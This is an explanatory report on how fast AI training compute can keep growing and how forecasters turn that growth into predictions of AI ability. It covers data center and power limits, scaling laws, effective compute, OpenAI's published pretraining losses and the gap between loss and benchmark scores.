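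Single data centers may not keep up with the growth of training compute for much longer. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest data center has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Training runs also get 1.4× longer each year, so the compute that one site can supply to a run grows 4.6× a year. Once runs stop getting longer, that growth would fall to 3.3×, and developers would have to spread a run over several sites to grow faster.

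The next known record is due later than the trend implies. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no other site overtakes it, the doubling time from Colossus 2 to Hyperion will be about 11 months.

Larger projects also take longer to prepare. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as typical for a cluster of over 100,000 H100s and one to three years for a very large data center, although xAI built the original Colossus, a cluster of that size, in 122 days. Such schedules can be too pessimistic. The same analysis projected Hyperion for late 2029 or 2030.

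### The ceilings for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade. If training compute kept growing 4× a year, the largest run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4.

| Constraint | What one developer could use | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
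| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several regions | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | As many training steps as fit in the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit. Its estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed by a factor of 4, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of 2 and a longer run by a factor of 3, which leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. That is more than Epoch AI expected at any one campus. But the American developer with the most power could use about 8 gigawatts by spreading a run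 across the country. This assumes that data centers for AI have 30 gigawatts by 2030, and that one company holds a third of it and devotes 80% of its share to the run.

The amount of usable text, video and audio limits how far training compute can grow. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, over 30 times the largest known training set of the time. Developers usually enlarge the model in proportion to the data, so 30 times the data would allow about 900 times the compute. Latency also limits training, because a network must finish one training step before it starts the next, and each step takes a minimum time. Processing more tokens per step helps, but only up to a point.

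Chip supply has since grown faster than the study projected. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.6× a year, it would pass 100 million in the second half of 2027, about three years earlier than projected. The study correctly identified advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in production, and Epoch AI later found that both had limited output in 2025. In power, the largest sites have already reached the low end of the study's range for a single campus.

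Training runs have fallen behind the 4× annual growth that the study assumed. If Grok 4 is still the largest, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 4.5× a year for four years.

Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* found that the main trends could continue to 2030, and named investor sentiment, regulation, supply bottlenecks and automated research as the most likely reasons for a change. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis of developers' shares concluded that growth in developers' compute is unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The two differ in tone but are compatible, since a single training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could be possible by 2030 even if developers' total compute grew more slowly by then. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, goes further and argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

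### Two early predictions of a slowdown

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated how long the fast trend that OpenAI had just published could last. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million, and if the trend continued, the cost of the largest training run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company willing to spend $20 billion could sustain the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the US government, with $200 billion, could sustain it for five to six. Specialized chips that made computing 1,000 times cheaper would add three or four years, so the trend could last about ten years at most.

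Carey was right that the trend had to end, but it ended long before training costs reached the $20 billion limit. GPT-4, the most expensive publicly announced run up to the end of 2023, cost about one five-hundredth of that. Carey had presented the limits as upper bounds, and the prediction was more accurate than that of OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who told a congressional committee that the trend would continue for another five years. If it had, there would have been a run in 2023 more than a thousand times larger than GPT-4.

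Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (January 2022) that by June 2026 a training run on the old trend would cost more than US GDP. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already done so, and pointed out that GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted.

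Their estimate of chip supply was far too high. They assumed that about 28 million Nvidia chips went to data centers each year, but Nvidia reportedly shipped 2.64 million in 2022. The error hardly affects the conclusion, because a trend that grows more than tenfold a year uses up a tenfold surplus in less than a year.

Lohn and Musser predicted what followed less well. They thought that coordinating thousands of chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and cited a system that used 4,480. Three years later, xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of over 100,000 chips. They also expected developers to turn from ever larger training runs to better algorithms and specialized applications, but the largest runs kept growing 4–5× a year until early 2025. Anthropic's progress in 2026 with runs below 10²⁶ FLOP is closer to what they predicted, although the company's total spending on compute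 was still growing 4× a year.

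## How compute growth is turned into forecasts of AI ability

To turn expected growth in training compute into a forecast of AI ability, most forecasters start from a scaling law. This is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its training compute.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, while one that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Researchers also call loss log-perplexity.

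### The scaling law

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that α was roughly 0.05. At that value, using five times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 8%, because 5^(−0.05) is about 0.923.

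If compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches C₀·g^t after t years. The reducible loss is then A·C₀^(−α)·g^(−αt). Each year multiplies it by g^(−α), a constant percentage cut. If compute grows 5× a year and α = 0.05, the reducible loss falls by about a third in five years. Because the percentage applies to a shrinking amount, the absolute fall in loss gets smaller each year.

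Other fits give a larger exponent. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155), a formula based on a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues. With this formula, five times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 22%. One reason for the difference is that Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula without the constant term E, which is 1.7 here. Even with the larger exponent, going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP lowers the total loss only from 1.84 to 1.80.

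### The forecasting argument

The argument from compute to ability has three premises:

- Training compute will keep growing.
- The scaling law will keep holding for larger models.
- Lower loss will bring greater ability.

In a typical extrapolation, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that if training compute keeps growing 5× a year until 2030, the largest runs will use about 3,000 times today's compute. That increase would cut the reducible loss by a third if α = 0.05, or by about 70% if α = 0.155. The same growth from Grok 4's training compute would give a run of 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, five times the largest run that Epoch AI thought a single campus could power by 2030.

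The formula gives a loss, but a forecaster still has to guess what a model with that loss could do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Effective compute

A scaling law describes one way of training, so forecasters account for improvements in algorithms and data by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen base year. If developers can reach the same result with a third of the compute they needed a year earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP relative to that earlier year.

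Gundlach and colleagues assume that efficiency improves 2.8× a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5×. If efficiency improves 2.8× a year and compute grows 5×, effective compute grows 14× a year. With α = 0.05, the reducible loss then falls by 12% a year. If compute stopped growing, the 2.8× efficiency gains alone would still cut the loss by 5% a year.

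Forecasters count training compute and efficiency separately because chips, power and money limit training compute, while efficiency depends on research. A forecast based on FLOP alone would also have been wrong about Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Efficiency is much harder to measure than compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different data. For runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9× a year.

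The low figure may reflect the size of the runs, which were 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. Many algorithms help more as training runs grow. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, in which a mixture of experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of the measured progress in algorithms would then depend on compute growth, and would slow if that growth slowed.

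### OpenAI's loss record

Until November 2026, outsiders could check scaling laws only on models whose developers had published enough detail. Then *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured them all on the same set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training.

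GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz pointed out that loss then hardly changed for almost three years, until GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss, as the scaling law predicts. In 2026 losses fell below 0.8, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

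METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 models over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio is between four and ten, depending on how METR fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

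If effective compute grows steadily, the scaling law predicts that loss will fall by less each year, but the yearly fall in OpenAI's record grew. This does not refute the law, because the law relates loss to compute and the record plots loss against time. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

Without that axis, almost any explanation fits. If none of the loss is irreducible, reducing it from 0.90 to 0.76 takes 29 times as much effective compute with α = 0.05, but only 3 times as much with α = 0.155. Both figures rise if part of the loss is irreducible. A 3-fold increase within a year would be unremarkable, while a 29-fold increase would be about twice the usual growth.

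gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, argued that OpenAI was catching up. It had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining, it could apply the stored-up improvements and the extra chips in quick succession. gw did not regard this as proven, but called it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticized METR for leaving it out.

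Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic partly tests this explanation, because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. If catching up were the whole explanation, Anthropic's loss should not have started falling faster. According to Techkoll, METR found that it also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Catching up therefore probably explains much of the break in OpenAI's trend, but something else seems to have sped up pretraining at both companies.

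Measurement problems could also explain some of the break. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress and made the early trend look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov's study of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that loss on code and loss on web text correlate strongly, so this effect may be small.

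Forecasts depend heavily on which explanation is right. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI's loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76, it would reach 0.70 in about five months. If the company was only catching up, its average rate since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, is the better guide, and reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

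Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared loss with ability in December 2026. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has about 130 points and GPT-5 about 150. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these figures:

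| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so the OpenAI and Anthropic losses are not comparable.

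o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their pretraining losses were almost the same. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gains 16.6 points a year, so the difference equals about 16 months of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, and Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not reflect its effects. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss.

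Lower loss still helps when models have similar later training. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model. According to 机器之心, the last model in Anthropic's record, an unreleased one from November 2026, has a much lower loss and is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2.

Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress came from something other than lower loss. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their base models' loss and their release dates. Among models with the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35–75%) did not come from lower loss. Ivanov was unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

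There was also a mismatch when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, as neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching change in trend. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those they write while reasoning. According to Techkoll, they hypothesise that the balance between this skill and loss has shifted over time at OpenAI. Ability could then have grown through better reasoning while loss was flat, and through lower loss later. This would explain why ability did not grow faster when loss began to fall faster, but not what caused the faster fall in loss.

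### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues linked compute directly to ability, without using loss. They measured ability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

In their model, the time horizon H depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor G:

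H = F(G·C)

Efficiency improves through experiments, which use an amount of compute X:

dG/dt ∝ G^(1−β)·X^λ

λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by G shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to X^λ/G^β. That rate is steady only if G^β grows as fast as X^λ, so the growth rate of G settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X. If F is a power law with exponent γ, and training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's compute, then:

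growth rate of H = γ·(1 + λ/β)·growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Slower compute growth holds back both training and the experiments that improve efficiency.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, as expected under a power law, and one shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They did not consider the evidence decisive because it came from only two families.

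The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, as reported in the press, which imply slower growth from about 2028. This slowdown moves the forecast date for an AI that completes month-long tasks 50% of the time from 2029 to 2033. For an AI that completes such tasks 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If compute growth halved, the doubling time would rise from 7 to 14 months. A milestone two doublings away would arrive 14 months late, and one six doublings away would arrive three and a half years late.

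The forecast depends heavily on using an equation for efficiency that does not include researchers. If AI systems could do the work of many researchers, and ideas mattered more than experiments, efficiency could grow faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out this "software-only singularity". Davidson thinks the need for large training runs is probably only a small obstacle to it.

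The model also assumes that the time horizon grew at a constant rate, but later data cast doubt on that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that growth had sped up on three of four measures of ability, including the time horizon, and that the trend for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as fast as for other models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that continued into late 2026, suggested that each developer sped up once, by about 2×, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI did in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If a new training method can double the pace without a matching jump in compute, the ratio between the two growth rates is not fixed. A slowdown in compute would still cause delays, but the model's forecast dates could be years off.

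### Whether the largest budgets keep their advantage

Gundlach and colleagues used the scaling law to argue that models trained on small budgets will catch up with the best ones. They compared a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with one whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57× a year. For both, hardware improves 1.4× a year and algorithms improve 2.8×.

At first, the large developer's growing budget creates a gap in loss between it and the small developer. The gap later narrows because the large developer has little reducible loss left to remove, while the small one is still catching up. With their formula, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, although the large developer then spends over 300,000 times as much as the small one. With Kaplan and colleagues' lower exponent, the gap peaks only after about ten years.

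A small gap in loss can become a large gap in ability, because many valuable tasks have a long series of steps and small differences in reliability compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 13% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues also found in their model that a large developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps. If the length of tasks that models can do (their time horizon) follows a power law, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a developer whose lead in effective compute keeps growing also has a growing lead in time horizon, even as the gap in loss closes.

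Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because the convergence argument applies to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it also holds for models that learn from their own attempts or from synthetic data. A developer with more compute can give its models more of this training, and the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much ability can change while loss stays the same.

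Their own evidence is mixed. The best cheap-to-run models were closing in on the best models overall, but when they used parameter counts as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. More recent data also suggest that convergence isn't happening. Open-weight developers mostly have less compute than the leading companies, and Ivanov estimates that their best models gained 13.3 ECI points a year, compared with 16.6 for the frontier as a whole.
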